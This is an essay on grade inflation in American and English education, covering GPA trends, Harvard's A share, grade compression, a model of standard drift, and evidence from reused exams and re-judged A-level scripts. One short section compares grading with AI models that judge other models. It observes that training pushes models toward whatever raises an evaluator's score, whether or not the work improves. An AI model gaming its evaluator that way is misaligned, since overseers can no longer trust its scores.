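# Grade inflation as a precedent for drift in evaluation standards

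## What grades measure and how far they have risen

Grade inflation is a rise in grades without a matching rise in the quality of the work. In the United States, average high school and college grades have climbed since the 1980s, and college grades had already jumped sharply in the 1960s. The rise is well documented, but it is harder to tell how much of it is inflation, because better work by better students would also raise grades and produce the same transcripts.

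Complaints about lenient grading are nearly as old as letter grades. According to ASCD, an association for educators, Harvard adopted letter grades in the 1880s, and a decade later some of its professors were complaining that colleagues gave A's and B's "too readily". Such complaints recur in every generation, so they are weak evidence that grading has changed in this one, and the case for grade inflation has to rest on the grades themselves.

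The history of grade inflation is also useful to developers of AI systems, who now use AI models to judge the work of other AI models. Schools offer a long record of what can happen when judges have little except each other's judgments to check their own against.

### What a grade is for

American instructors typically grade with letters from A down to F, with pluses and minuses, and the registrar converts the letters to numbers: 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-minus, 3.3 for a B-plus, 3.0 for a B, 2.7 for a B-minus, and so on down to zero. A student's grade point average (GPA) is the mean of these numbers across courses, usually weighted by credits. Two A's, a B-plus and a B in courses of equal weight make a GPA of 3.58. A seemingly small rise of 0.3 in the national average means the average grade has risen a full notch, such as from a B to a B-plus.

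Teachers use a single letter grade for several purposes. Claybaugh (2025), Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, says in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* that grades should motivate students to engage with a course, show them whether they have mastered the material, and distinguish the strongest work for honors, prizes and graduate admissions. A fourth purpose is certification, which matters most in high school. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Easy A's, Less Pay* that students who fail a class have to retake it to earn credit, and that those who never earn credit in key classes don't get a diploma.

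Certification needs a grading scale with only one line, between pass and fail, in roughly the right place. Feedback needs gradations along the whole scale, and distinction needs room at the top. So a scale can still work for certification long after it has stopped being useful for distinction. Harvard's faculty described something close to this when Claybaugh's office surveyed them. They said their grades still separated work that met expectations from work that did not, but showed little beyond that.

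People also disagree about what a grade measures. The students in the same survey talked almost entirely about effort. They felt a grade was fair when they worked hard and got an A, and only one student mentioned skills or mastery. (The office surveyed people in representative roles, such as peer advisors and members of a student committee, so the sample wasn't random.) Harvard's written guidelines instead base grades on the work and reserve the A for "exceptional quality".

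The balance among these purposes may have shifted over time. Rojstaczer and Healy (2010) argue in *Grading in American Colleges and Universities* that grading began as an internal way to measure and motivate students. They say it became mainly a way for outsiders to evaluate graduates sometime in the 1950s or 1960s, when graduate and professional schools began using numerical measures in admissions. Their evidence is fairly thin. It consists of the timing and recollections such as that of a Dartmouth professor who wrote that the faculty inflated grades so that graduates would have "more A's to wave around". But the distinction is useful, because a college has a much clearer reason to inflate grades that employers will see than grades meant only for its students.

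Grading can be absolute or relative. In absolute grading, the instructor judges the work against a fixed description of quality, so in principle everyone in the class could get an A, or nobody. In relative grading, she judges it against the other work in the group, as when a department fixes the share of A's in advance. Harvard's guideline is absolute, while the cap that its faculty approved in May 2026, which takes effect in fall 2027, is relative. *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), an editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, objects that a common standard is different from a common distribution. It argues, for example, that in Mathematics 55, which students enter only with substantial preparation, a fixed share of A's would force people who have already distinguished themselves to compete for further distinction.

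In practice the two methods overlap. "Exceptional" is a comparative word, and an instructor learns what counts as exceptional mostly from the work she grades and the grades her colleagues give. The written description of a grade can therefore stay the same for decades while the work that people take it to describe changes.

### The American record

Conversable Economist (2016) noted that no one systematically collected data on the distribution of American college grades, and that individual researchers had done so instead. Rojstaczer, a former geology professor at Duke, and Healy, a computer scientist at Furman University, assembled the best-known long series. Their 2010 paper used recent grades from over 160 colleges and universities with more than two million students, and historical grades from over 80. By 2016 the database covered over 400 schools. The sample is very large but not random,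 because it depends on what colleges publish and what administrators and archivists agree to share.

Rojstaczer and Healy's series shows an uneven rise. Grades rose measurably in the 1930s and 1940s, then rapidly in the 1960s, a jump they call unique. Grades then held still or fell for about a decade. They began rising again in the 1980s and were still rising when Rojstaczer and Healy wrote. Any explanation that says grades rise by their own momentum has to account for why they stopped rising for that decade.

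The mix of letter grades also changed. PolitiFact checked a claim against a 2011 study that followed grades from 1960 into the 2000s, and confirmed that A's had risen from around 15 percent of all college grades in 1960 to about 43 percent. According to Conversable Economist, the shares of C's and D's fell sharply in the 1960s and have kept falling, and A's became the most common grade in the mid-1990s.

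Denning and colleagues report that average grades have risen nationally in high school and college since the mid-1980s, and they also present detailed records from Los Angeles. *Grade Inflation in College*, a BestColleges guide for prospective students, cites federal figures for college GPA.

| Students | Period | Average GPA | Rise per decade | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year colleges | 1983 to 2013 | about 2.85 to 3.15 | 0.10 | Conversable Economist |
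| Colleges, federal figures | 1990 to 2020 | 2.81 to 3.15 | 0.11 | BestColleges |
| Colleges | since the mid-1980s | up 0.35 | about 0.09 | Denning and colleagues |
| High schools | since the mid-1980s | up 0.48 | about 0.12 | Denning and colleagues |
| Los Angeles high schools | 2004 to 2013 | 2.25 to 2.45 | about 0.22 | Denning and colleagues |

In all three college series, grades rose by roughly a tenth of a point per decade, the same figure Rojstaczer and Healy gave in 2010. The series may share some underlying data, so they may not be fully independent. High school grades have risen somewhat faster. Grades in Los Angeles rose faster still, though that series covers only nine years in one district. Denning and colleagues found a very similar trend in Maryland's public high schools between 2013 and 2023.

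The average rise depends on the starting date. A series that begins in the mid-1980s, right after the flat stretch, includes the whole second rise and none of the pause before it. A series that begins in 1970 would show a slower average rise, and one that begins in 1960 would also include the big jump.

Harvard is far from typical, but its figures are unusually detailed and have prompted much of the recent argument. According to Claybaugh, A's made up 24 percent of all grades in Harvard College in 2005, 40.3 percent in 2015 and 60.2 percent in 2025. Press accounts differ slightly. CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded* gives 20 percent for 2005, but Harvard's own figure is the better one to use.

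Claybaugh reports that grades typically rose slowly in the early 2010s, rose faster in the late 2010s, spiked during the year of remote teaching, and then flattened. The rise began before the pandemic. The gains in the two decades were roughly similar, at about 16 percentage points in the first and 20 in the second.

Grades rise less steadily within a single department. Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, gives the share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses for each year from 2015-16: 30 percent, 32, 33, 44, 41, 54, 58, 55, 59, 62 and 66. Over half of the rise came in two jumps, one before the pandemic and one in 2020-21, and the share fell twice. A philosopher comparing any two consecutive years could reasonably have attributed a rise to a good batch of students.

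Grades have also risen at other selective universities. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants states to regulate grading at public universities, reports in its brief *A for Average* that the share of Yale grades that were A or A-minus rose from 67 percent in 2010-11 to nearly 79 percent in 2022-23. At Emory College, the share of students with a GPA of 3.5 or higher rose from 41.5 percent in 2005 to more than 70 percent in 2025.

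### What happens near the top of the scale

Rojstaczer and Healy compare grades to a currency, which they think is by nature subject to inflation. But grades, unlike prices, have a maximum, here 4.0. If all prices double, a coat that cost twice as much as a shirt still does. When grading becomes more lenient, excellent work that already gets an A can't be graded higher, while good work moves up to an A as well. This crowding near the top of the scale is called compression, and it makes grades less able to distinguish good work from better work.

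Harvard's figures imply that two grades drawn at random from 2005 had about a 6 percent chance of both being A's, in which case the letters could not be used to rank them. That chance was 16 percent in 2015 and 36 percent in 2025.

The effect is more extreme across whole transcripts. The GPA cutoff for a summa degree, Harvard's highest honor, was 3.989 in 2025. A student who takes four courses a semester for eight semesters can get only one A-minus and still qualify, because a second would lower her GPA to about 3.98. Students just above and below the cutoff probably differ little in the quality of their work over four years. Claybaugh reports that some prize committees now rely on confidential letters to learn which of the many students with A's stood out.

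Compression and inflation often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If every student in a class wrote an exceptional paper, an honest instructor would give them all A's, and the grades would be completely compressed but not inflated. The Crimson board makes roughly this point about Mathematics 55. A department that raised all its D's to C's would inflate its grades without crowding more students into the top grades.

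The ceiling also makes the historical record harder to interpret. Once a piece of work gets an A, easing the standard further doesn't change its grade. A GPA that levels off near the top of the scale could therefore mean that graders have stopped relaxing their standards, or that they are still relaxing them but grades have little room left to rise. The ceiling alone probably doesn't explain why Harvard's GPA flattened after the pandemic, since about 40 percent of grades were still below an A in 2025. But a flat GPA at 3.8 is much weaker evidence of a steady standard than a flat GPA at 2.8 would be.

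### Quality, standard and drift

A standard is the quality of work that a grader requires for a given grade. Suppose ten graders, working independently, all give an essay a B-plus in 1995. In 2015, ten other graders all give the same essay an A-minus.

The graders in each group agree perfectly. If a dean in 2015 suspects a mistake and gives the essay to an eleventh colleague, she gets another A-minus. The essay's grade has risen one step, even though nobody in either group was careless and there is no single grade to correct.

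This is standard drift, a gradual change in the standard that most graders share. Each grade agrees with current practice, but its meaning changes over time. An error, by contrast, is one grader's departure from the standard of the time, as when a tired instructor gives that essay a C in 1995 and the other nine don't. Colleagues can catch an error by regrading the essay, but they can't catch drift this way because their own standards have drifted too.

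In general form:

grade = f(quality, standard at time t)

The simplest version of f is a subtraction. Put quality and standard on the same scale as grades, and write g = q − s(t), where q is the quality of the work and s(t) is how demanding graders are in year t. The change in average grades between two years is then

Δg = Δq − Δs

College GPA has risen by 0.35 points since the mid-1980s. This could mean that students' work improved by 0.35 under an unchanged standard, that the work stayed the same while the standard fell by 0.35, or that the work got worse by 0.10 while the standard fell by 0.45. The rise alone can't separate the change in work from the change in standard, and collecting more transcripts doesn't help, because a larger sample only measures the rise more precisely.

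The same notation explains why checks among current graders come up empty. Give each grader i a level bias b(i), which is a constant tendency to score too high or too low, and add a one-off error e(i) for the essay at hand:

g(i) = q − s(t) + b(i) + e(i)

When two graders mark the same essay, subtracting one grade from the other leaves the difference in their biases plus the difference in their errors. The essay's quality cancels, as intended, but so does s(t). Claybaugh recommends that teaching fellows who grade different sections of a course practice on the same papers before they assign final grades. This is a good way to reduce unfairness between sections, which students had complained about, but it has no effect on whatever the fellows have in common.

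Level bias can be large and still do limited harm if it stays constant and people know about it. Rojstaczer and Healy estimate that science departments grade about 0.4 points lower than humanities departments. The gaps between disciplines go back at least 40 years, and an employer who knows about them can correct for them.

Colleges differ from one another in a similar way. Rojstaczer and Healy found that they could roughly predict a school's average GPA as 2.8 plus 0.005 times a selectivity score, plus another 0.2 if the school is private. The score averages the percentage of students with high school GPAs above 3.75, the percentage from the top tenth of their high school class, and the percentage of applicants the school rejected. A public college with a score of 60 has a predicted average of 3.1, and an equally selective private one 3.3. The formula describes only one period, so an employer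 who kept using it would misread later transcripts, and nothing on them would show that it was out of date.

Unlike the two sets of ten graders, a real faculty includes people who can compare its current standard with one they remember from another university or an earlier decade. Harvard's new arrivals told Claybaugh's office that they were surprised by how leniently its courses were graded, and long-serving professors were struck by the difference from the recent past. Their testimony is some evidence of drift. But a professor who remembers the students of 2005 as stronger may be remembering the best of them, and a newcomer may have come from a harsher department, which would be a difference in level rather than a sign of drift.

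An external anchor, a measure of quality that does not depend on graders' current habits, would show whether the standard has changed. The best kind is an identical exam reused for years. If performance on it is the same in both periods, then the change in quality, Δq, is zero and any change in grades must come from the standard. Denning, Patterson and Warnick (2022) used such an exam at one public liberal arts college and found that grades rose even when exam performance was held fixed.

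Standardized tests are a less reliable benchmark. In the Los Angeles data, GPA rose by 0.23 among students who scored close to the average on a state test, and by 0.34 among those more than three standard deviations above it. These groups are defined relative to the average, so if the whole district had improved, students in the middle would have improved too, and their higher grades could reflect greater skill. Denning and colleagues therefore emphasize the top group, arguing that students already that far ahead are unlikely to have gained much.

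Old grades do not provide a fixed standard for grading today. Claybaugh suggests the 2015 grade distribution as a useful target for Harvard's current instructors. Matching it would restore the 2015 share of A's and relieve some of the grade compression, but it would restore the 2015 standard only if students' work is as good now as it was then, which grades can't show.

### Why anyone would compare this with AI

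An AI evaluator is a model that scores or ranks outputs, either to test a system or to supply its training signal. Developers use evaluators largely for tasks with no answer key, such as judging an essay or a piece of advice, and often check them by measuring how well they agree with one another or with human graders. As with the ten graders, this check can't detect a change in standard that all the judges share. The evaluators' judgments also help train later models, including later evaluators, much as people graded by one generation go on to grade the next. Training also creates optimization pressure, a push towards whatever raises the evaluator's score, whether or not the work improves. These are reasons to take the comparison with grading seriously, but they fall well short of showing that AI evaluators drift. Unlike a professor, an evaluator can be stored unchanged and run again on the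 same essay ten years later.

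## Whether students' work improved as grades rose

Grades can rise for decades without any grader relaxing her standard. Students may do better work, or the mix of students and courses may change, which can raise the average even if no student does better work than before. Both explanations leave Δs at zero in the equation Δg = Δq − Δs. Each has serious defenders, some of whom have doubted that grades rose much.

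### The case for the grades

Kohn (2002), in *The Dangerous Myth of Grade Inflation*, thought it unclear whether grades at most colleges had risen at all, according to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly, *The Lake Wobegone Effect*. He relied on Clifford Adelman, an analyst at the U.S. Department of Education. Adelman spent five years studying the college transcripts of 21,000 people, who had attended over 3,000 institutions, and found that grades "actually declined slightly" over two decades, according to Kohn's list of references, *Grade Inflation Sources*. Adelman (2004), in *Principal Indicators of Student Academic Histories in Postsecondary Education, 1972-2000*, later covered 30 years of transcripts from three classes of high school seniors. Education Week (2004) reported that these findings also raised questions about claims of grade inflation.

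Transcripts are better evidence than surveys. ASCD quotes Kohn's remark that self-reported grades are "notoriously unreliable", and some of the best-known high school figures are self-reported. For example, the share of students who said they had an A or A-minus average rose from 18.3 percent in 1992 to 32.8 percent in 2006.

But Adelman's decline and the rise that Rojstaczer and Healy documented mostly occurred in different years. Adelman's data run from the early 1970s, after the jump of the 1960s, to the early 1990s, so they cover the whole flat period but only the start of the second rise. His transcripts are a good reason to doubt that grades have risen continuously since the 1960s, but not to think that they stopped rising after 1993.

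Inside Higher Ed covered a later analysis of the cohorts of 1972, 1982 and 1992, in which average GPA fell from 2.73 to 2.50 and then to 2.33. Adelman had reported that grades fell "slightly", so the size of this much steeper fall deserves some suspicion, and Rojstaczer objected that his own data and other published work conflicted with these figures. The analysis also tested whether grades had lost their value as a signal. Among graduates of four-year colleges, students with higher grades were as likely as ever to enter a prestigious profession. The link between grades and pay weakened slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

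This kind of test would catch some forms of inflation and miss others. Suppose every college adds 0.3 points to every GPA, about the difference between a B and a B+. The students' ranking and the gaps between them stay the same, so grades predict careers as well as before, even though the standard has fallen. Grades lose predictive power when leniency is uneven or when grades bunch near the maximum. If standards loosen gradually and equally everywhere, neither has to happen until grades are already high.

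Other defenders accept that grades rose but propose innocent causes. A college that attracts better students should give better grades, and *Postsecondary Attainment, Attendance, Curriculum, and Performance* (Adelman, Daniel and Berkovits, 2003) found higher GPAs at more selective colleges. Better students could explain much of the rise at a college like Yale, but they are a weaker explanation for the rise nationwide, because a strong student who goes to Yale is one fewer at another college.

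The effect of the growing share of women is easier to assess. Women made up 47 percent of students in 1975 and 56 percent in 1997, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Evaluation and the Academy*. If women earn higher grades than men, this shift raises the average GPA, but even with a gap of a full notch (0.3 points), nine more women in every hundred students would raise it by less than 0.03. College GPAs have risen by more than ten times that since the mid-1980s.

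Changes in course choice have a similarly modest effect. Grades average 0.4 points higher in humanities departments than in science departments, so moving a tenth of all enrollments from science to the humanities would raise the overall average by 0.04 points if students' work and each department's standards stayed the same.

Easier withdrawal could raise average grades more. Suppose a class has 19 students who average 3.0 and one who fails, for a class average of 2.85. If the college lets the failing student withdraw late in the semester, the average rises to 3.0. That increase of 0.15 is close to half of the national rise in college grades. Defenders of current grading have a point here, since transcripts may show fewer F's even though the same students are doing the same work.

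Teaching may also have improved. Claybaugh reports that Harvard's faculty have paid more attention to teaching since 2007, and that many have redesigned their courses, for instance by replacing one or two high-stakes exams with frequent smaller assignments. A course designed for mastery lets students practice, get feedback and try again until they meet the standard. If the design works, more students will meet it, and an honest instructor will give more A's. But some of the faculty who made these changes found that small assignments were better at rewarding effort than at evaluating performance, and left students believing they had mastered material that they hadn't.

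Harvard students also say they are working harder. On course evaluations, they reported spending 5.55 hours a week outside class on each course in spring 2015 and 6.30 in spring 2025, an increase of about 14 percent. They were also taking more courses. The share taking exactly four in a semester fell from about 83 percent in 2015-16 to 73 percent in 2024-25, and nearly all of the others took five or more. So total reported work rose by a larger percentage than hours per course.

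In a Crimson survey, 69 percent of the faculty who responded agreed at least somewhat that students don't sufficiently prioritize coursework, although it is unclear how well the respondents represent the faculty as a whole. Humanities instructors told Claybaugh's office that they had trimmed their reading lists and replaced novels with short stories. Students could still be spending more time on coursework. Claybaugh thinks they now arrive with less practice at reading difficult prose, and a student who reads more slowly can spend more hours on a shorter list. But an essay that took longer to write isn't necessarily better, so longer hours wouldn't show that students' work had improved.

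### National cohorts and nine universities

Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) tested most of these explanations in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased*, though they began with a puzzle about graduation. The share of American college students who finished a degree fell in the 1970s and 1980s, then rose from about 1990, even though nearly everything that might affect it was changing in ways that would be expected to lower it. A larger share of high school graduates was going to college, which probably brought in weaker students. Seventeen-year-olds' scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test, had barely changed since the 1970s. Students were studying less and working more hours for pay, and college cost more.

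Denning and colleagues compared two federal surveys that followed national samples of the high school classes of 1992 and 2004 into college. Average first-year GPA rose from 2.44 to 2.65, while the average entrant's rank on a high school math test fell from the 59th percentile to the 56th.

The 0.21-point rise in grades between the classes of 1992 and 2004 grew to between 0.28 and 0.32 points after adjusting for various combinations of math scores, parents' education and income, race, gender, type of college, major and high school courses. If better preparation explained the rise, comparing similar students should have shrunk it. Based on these factors, the students of 2004 should have earned slightly lower grades than those of 1992.

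A percentile is a rank, so it can't show whether a whole generation has improved. To rule out such an improvement, the comparison relies on the flat NAEP scores and on international tests that also show no gains among American 15-year-olds. Denning and colleagues cite an analysis that examined excuses for the flat scores, including that teenagers have stopped taking tests like NAEP seriously, and found none convincing.

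Stronger entrants do seem to have helped at the most selective private colleges, where changes in students' backgrounds and scores predicted a graduation rate about 2.7 percentage points higher in the later class. At other public and private nonprofit colleges, the same calculation predicted little change or a decline. The samples for individual types of college are small, but the pattern suggests that the "better students" defense is strongest at the colleges where people argue most about grades.

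Withdrawal explains the national data less well. Removing failing students from the record mainly raises GPAs at the bottom of the distribution, but GPAs rose throughout the distribution at every kind of college except for-profit ones.

Denning and colleagues calculated that higher first-year GPAs could account for 3.57 of the 3.77 percentage points by which the graduation rate rose between the two classes. They warn against reading this as a clean causal estimate, because GPA depends on things like the type of college a student attends. The estimate also can't separate learning from leniency, since students would get higher grades and be more likely to graduate whether they learned more or their instructors relaxed their standards.

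Surveys contain only so much detail about each student, so they turned to the registrars' records of nine large public universities, including Purdue, Georgia Tech and Virginia Tech. More than half a million students entered these universities between 1990 and 2000. First-year GPA rose by 0.019 points a year. The researchers then compared students from the same zip code, with the same SAT scores, at the same university, in the same major and with the same first-semester courses. Among these near-twins, GPA still rose by 0.014 points a year. (The trend is steeper than the simple gap between the entrants of 1990 and those of 2000, who averaged 2.68 and 2.79, so the size of the rise depends somewhat on how one measures it.)

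The controls therefore account for about a quarter of the trend, nearly all of it through SAT scores, while demographics, majors and courses contribute almost nothing. This is fairly strong evidence against a changed mix of students and courses as the main cause, at least for large public universities in the 1990s. It doesn't address the possibility that later students learned more in college than earlier students with identical records, because SAT scores measure only what students could do before college.

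### The same exam in different years

To find out whether students had learned more, Denning and colleagues used final exam scores from an unnamed public liberal arts college. First-year students there take the same set of required courses with common final exams, and the records include every student's scores and grades. The data cover 14,193 students who entered between 2001 and 2012.

Across all first-year courses, grades rose by 0.025 points a year. The rise was 0.024 after adjustment for courses and student characteristics, and 0.021 after further adjustment for scores on the finals. If students had been learning much more, their exam scores would have climbed, and the last adjustment would have removed much of the trend.

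If the finals became harder, an unchanged score would conceal better learning. When the researchers asked the people in charge of the courses, none said that the exams had become harder. Fifty-eight percent said that the difficulty had stayed about the same or fallen, and the other 42 percent couldn't tell or didn't answer. To avoid relying on memory, the researchers also read every final from two required science courses question by question. In each course, 9 of the 12 were identical to a final from another year. Machines or teams of instructors graded the finals, so a single lenient professor had little influence on the scores.

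Among students with the same score on the same final exam, course grades rose by 0.060 points a year. Adjusting for the exam version and the score separately gives 0.053. At 0.060 points a year, grades rose by about 0.66 points from the 2001 entrants to the 2012 entrants, roughly the difference between a B-minus and a B-plus.

Most explanations that don't involve lower standards fail here. Students who withdraw don't take the final, so the comparison excludes them. The comparison is made within two required courses, so a change in the mix of courses students take can't affect it. If the old exams had leaked, later students would have needed less knowledge to reach a given score, so standards would have fallen by more than the estimate.

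Students may have improved on the rest of the coursework, since the final counted for only 20 to 26 percent of the grade. If it counted for a quarter and instructors' standards never changed, later students must have scored about 0.88 points higher on everything else, most of a letter grade, to earn course grades 0.66 points higher than earlier students with the same final scores. They might have collaborated more on homework or found worked solutions online. By the strict definition, such grades wouldn't be inflated, because the work that instructors graded was better, even if the students knew no more at the end of the course. But better coursework seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, because students would have had to improve that much without doing any better on the final.

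A bigger problem is that the result comes from two courses at one college, and grades in those courses rose almost three times as fast as in first-year courses there overall. The reused exams are good evidence that a standard can fall while every routine check looks fine, but they are only weak evidence of how far standards fell elsewhere. Denning and colleagues conclude only that grade inflation is likely to be at least part of the explanation for rising grades and graduation rates, and they allow that more learning may also have contributed in other settings.

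### School grades and test scores

High schools test their students much more often than colleges do, so it should be easier to compare grades with learning there, but many of the comparisons don't measure change over time. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, reports that between 2005 and 2016 more than a third of North Carolina students who got a B in Algebra 1 failed to score "proficient" on the state's exam. It calls this static grade inflation, as distinct from a dynamic kind that develops over time. The North Carolina figure is a sign of level bias. A state could produce the same figure if its teachers had always graded generously or if it set a very demanding bar for proficiency.

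Gershenson (2018) matched transcripts with end-of-course exam scores and ACT scores for every public school student in North Carolina who took Algebra 1 from 2004-05 to 2015-16, partly to find out whether it had become easier to get an A. Denning and colleagues (2022) cite him for the finding that high school GPAs grew faster in affluent schools than in less affluent ones. That could mean that affluent schools relaxed their grading standards more, or that their students improved more.

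The Los Angeles and Maryland records that Denning and colleagues used in 2026 include each student's grades and test scores, but the researchers standardized the scores within each grade level and year, so the scores wouldn't show a general improvement. Students in Los Angeles may have improved, since the graduation rate there rose from below 50 percent in the early 2000s to 70 percent by 2014, but passing grades that were easier to get could also have raised it.

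The Los Angeles figures also changed between versions of the study. In the 2026 version, GPA rose more among top scorers than among average ones. An earlier draft, *LA Grade Inflation*, reported the opposite, with a rise of 0.41 for average scorers and 0.17 for the top group. Grades rose in both groups in both versions, but the exact size of the rise shouldn't be given much weight, even for the top group, which the argument relies on most.

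Most of the 2026 study compares teachers with one another. The researchers estimate how much higher each teacher grades than her students' scores and earlier grades would predict, and they remove anything that all teachers share in a given year. In the notation used for graders, this measures b(i), and s(t) drops out. The study does help answer the objection that a generous grader might really be a good teacher whose students gain skills that tests miss. If so, her students should do better the following year, but they do slightly worse.

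Grades also reflect things that tests don't measure, such as effort and attendance. If grades rise but test scores don't, teachers may have started giving more weight to effort. Los Angeles teachers gave separate grades for effort and cooperation, which makes this explanation somewhat weaker there, although a teacher could still count effort in the academic grade.

National test scores are comparable from year to year, so they don't have the standardization problem. According to two 2007 federal reports cited by ASCD, high school GPAs rose from 2.68 in 1990 to 2.98 in 2005, and more students said they were taking college-preparatory classes, but seniors' reading scores on NAEP fell between 1992 and 2005. Claybaugh points out that seniors' reading scores were lower in 2024 than in 2015. Denning and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Sanchez and Moore, researchers at the testing company ACT,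 for the claim that college admission test scores haven't kept pace with grades.

These comparisons are crude because a national reading test covers only a small part of what teachers grade. But reading scores fell over these periods while grades rose. The higher grades would be justified only if students' work had improved substantially in ways that did not raise their reading scores.

### First-class degrees in England

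English universities class degrees, from highest to lowest, as first, upper second, lower second or third. The share of graduates getting a first rose from 15.8 percent in 2010-11 to 37.7 percent in 2020-21, then fell to 28.8 percent by 2023-24. The Office for Students' *Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026) estimates how much of the rise the regulator can attribute to changes in who was graduating. It covers full-time British students at 142 universities and colleges.

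The regulator's statisticians modeled how a graduate's chance of a first depended on her university, subject, age, year of graduation and school qualifications. They then estimated what share of later graduates would have received firsts if universities had still awarded degrees as they did in 2010-11. The estimate for 2023-24 was 17.7 percent. The changed mix of students therefore accounts for about 2 of the 13 percentage points by which the share of firsts rose, and about 11 points are unexplained.

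Those 11 points are about 40 percent of all firsts awarded in 2023-24 and about 85 percent of the rise in firsts since 2010-11. The Office for Students' *Proportion of top grades falls to pre-pandemic levels* uses the first kind of figure when it describes nearly half of top grades as unexplained. The share of the rise is the better figure for understanding why grades rose. When firsts and upper seconds are counted together, the model explains none of the rise. It predicts 67.4 percent for 2023-24, almost exactly the share in 2010-11, but the actual share was 77.2 percent.

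The regulator uses "unexplained" to mean only that the characteristics in the model can't account for the change, and it acknowledges that better teaching might. Wonkhe (2026), a higher education publication, notes that many of the universities with the most unexplained top degrees take pride in serving students from under-represented and non-traditional backgrounds. If such a university became very good at helping students with weak school grades, or began grading them more leniently, the result in this model would be the same rise in unexplained degrees. Either change could explain why the share getting firsts rose from 6.7 to 23.9 percent among graduates who had entered with three D's at A-level, the school-leaving exams.

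The unexplained part of the rise in firsts went from 13.4 percentage points in 2018-19 to 21.9 in 2020-21, during the pandemic, and was down to 11.1 by 2023-24. Teaching and learning don't usually improve that much in two years and then get worse again in three, and a pandemic is an unlikely time for teaching to be at its best. Universities had changed how they assessed students and awarded degrees, and the regulator says its model can't account for this. So at least the temporary part of the rise probably came from how universities awarded degrees. The rest built up gradually over the 2010s, and better teaching could still explain it.

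Some of the recent fall in unexplained firsts may be an artifact. The model measures entrants' ability by their school qualifications, and the grading standards for those can drift too. During the pandemic, teachers assessed those qualifications in place of the usual exams, and the affected students began graduating in 2022-23. The predicted share of firsts then rose from 15.5 percent in 2021-22 to 17.7 percent two years later. If the teachers' assessments were generous, the model overestimates these students' ability and so understates how many firsts are unexplained.

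### Fifty years of A-level scripts

In *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, Jones, Wheadon and colleagues checked that anchor directly for one subject. They asked mathematicians to compare 66 exam scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012, each with a secure grade of A, B or E (the lowest pass).

To hide the age of the work, a researcher retyped the questions and rewrote the students' answers by hand, leaving out all marks and comments. The judges were 20 doctoral students in mathematics from various countries, most of whom didn't know the exams. Each judge saw 250 pairs of answers and decided which student in each pair was the better mathematician, without having to decide what an A should look like. When asked afterwards, none of them guessed what the study was about.

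To turn 5,000 such choices into a scale, Jones and colleagues gave each answer i a quality θ(i) and used a standard model of paired comparisons:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(i) − θ(j)))

Two answers of equal quality each win half the time, and the larger the difference in quality, the more often the better answer wins. A script's quality is the average quality of its answers. Because the same judges compare work from every year, the method replaces four historical standards with a single modern one.

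By that modern standard, a B in 1996 or 2012 was roughly equivalent to an E in the 1960s. The archive had no B scripts from 1996, so the claim for that year depends on the pattern among the A's and E's. Jones and colleagues found no decline between 1996 and 2012, and the later scripts scored slightly higher. But that comparison used only 24 scripts and could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

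The judges might have favored the 1960s students only because those students had attempted harder questions. To check, Jones and colleagues wrote a perfect answer to every question and had 18 of the judges compare those, and the same pattern appeared. They take this as evidence that the difficulty of the questions hadn't distorted the main result. It also suggests that part of the decline came from the exam papers. If full marks on a 1996 paper looked less impressive than full marks on a 1964 paper, the papers had become less demanding, and the standard for a grade could have fallen even if the examiners marked as strictly as ever.

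There are no scripts from the 1970s or 1980s, so the study can only date the fall to between 1968 and 1996. Other evidence is patchy. Jones and colleagues describe work by Coe, who compared A-level grades with scores on a separate ability test and found that standards in mathematics fell by more than three grades between 1988 and 2006. That is hard to reconcile with a fall of roughly three grades over the whole half century. Coe warned about changes in the syllabus and the test. Government reviews covering 1998 to 2007 concluded that standards had held, but the experts who conducted them lacked confidence in their own judgments.

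Jones and colleagues also concede that mathematicians today may value different things from mathematicians in 1964. Students in the 1960s were trying to satisfy the examiners of their own time, and if modern judges had preferred the newer style, that preference would have looked like an improvement. The judges preferred the older scripts, so a simple bias towards the familiar doesn't explain the result.

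### Unexplained and inflated

Several of these studies, in different settings, measure a rise in grades, subtract the part associated with measurable changes in students, and report what is left.

| Grades | Rise before adjustment | Rise left over | Share left over | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year GPA, high school classes of 1992 and 2004 | 0.21 | 0.28 to 0.32 | more than all | Denning and colleagues |
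| First-year GPA, nine public universities, 1990 to 2000 | 0.019 a year | 0.014 a year | 74% | Denning and colleagues |
| First-year course grades, one college, 2001 to 2012 | 0.025 a year | 0.021 a year | 84% | Denning and colleagues |
| Firsts in England, 2010-11 to 2023-24 | 13.0 points | 11.1 points | 85% | Office for Students |
| Firsts and upper seconds in England, 2010-11 to 2023-24 | 9.7 points | 9.8 points | all | Office for Students |

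None of these shares is the share of the rise that is inflation. Split the change in quality into a part that the researchers measured and a part that they didn't. What is left over is then

Δg − Δq(measured) = Δq(unmeasured) − Δs

The leftover overstates the fall in the standard if students' work improved in ways that nobody recorded, and understates it if their work got worse in ways that nobody recorded. The second possibility deserves some attention for American colleges before 2010, because students were spending less time studying. Denning and colleagues note that students may have become more efficient at studying, but the gain would have to be big enough to make up for the lost hours.

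The national surveys and the English model don't measure what students learned at university, so better teaching could account for almost any share of the rise in grades they leave unexplained. With the reused science finals, better coursework is nearly the only improvement that could have gone unmeasured. The finals are therefore more convincing evidence of a falling standard than the English model, even though they cover only two courses and the model covers several million degrees. The English figures are convincing mainly for the pandemic years, when the unexplained change in grades swung too quickly for teaching to be the likely cause.

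The combined evidence makes it unlikely that better students, a changed mix or better work account for most of the rise in American grades between 1990 and 2012, but it does not give a national figure for inflation. It also gives little support to the idea that standards always fall, since those in A-level mathematics may well have held steady for 16 years after a long decline.

Whether students' work improved during Harvard's most recent rise in grades is almost untested. None of the college comparisons in the United States includes students who entered after 2012. For the following decade, when A's went from two-fifths of Harvard's grades to three-fifths, the evidence on the quality of the work is mostly students' reports of their hours and professors' memories of their students.

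## The case that incentives raised grades

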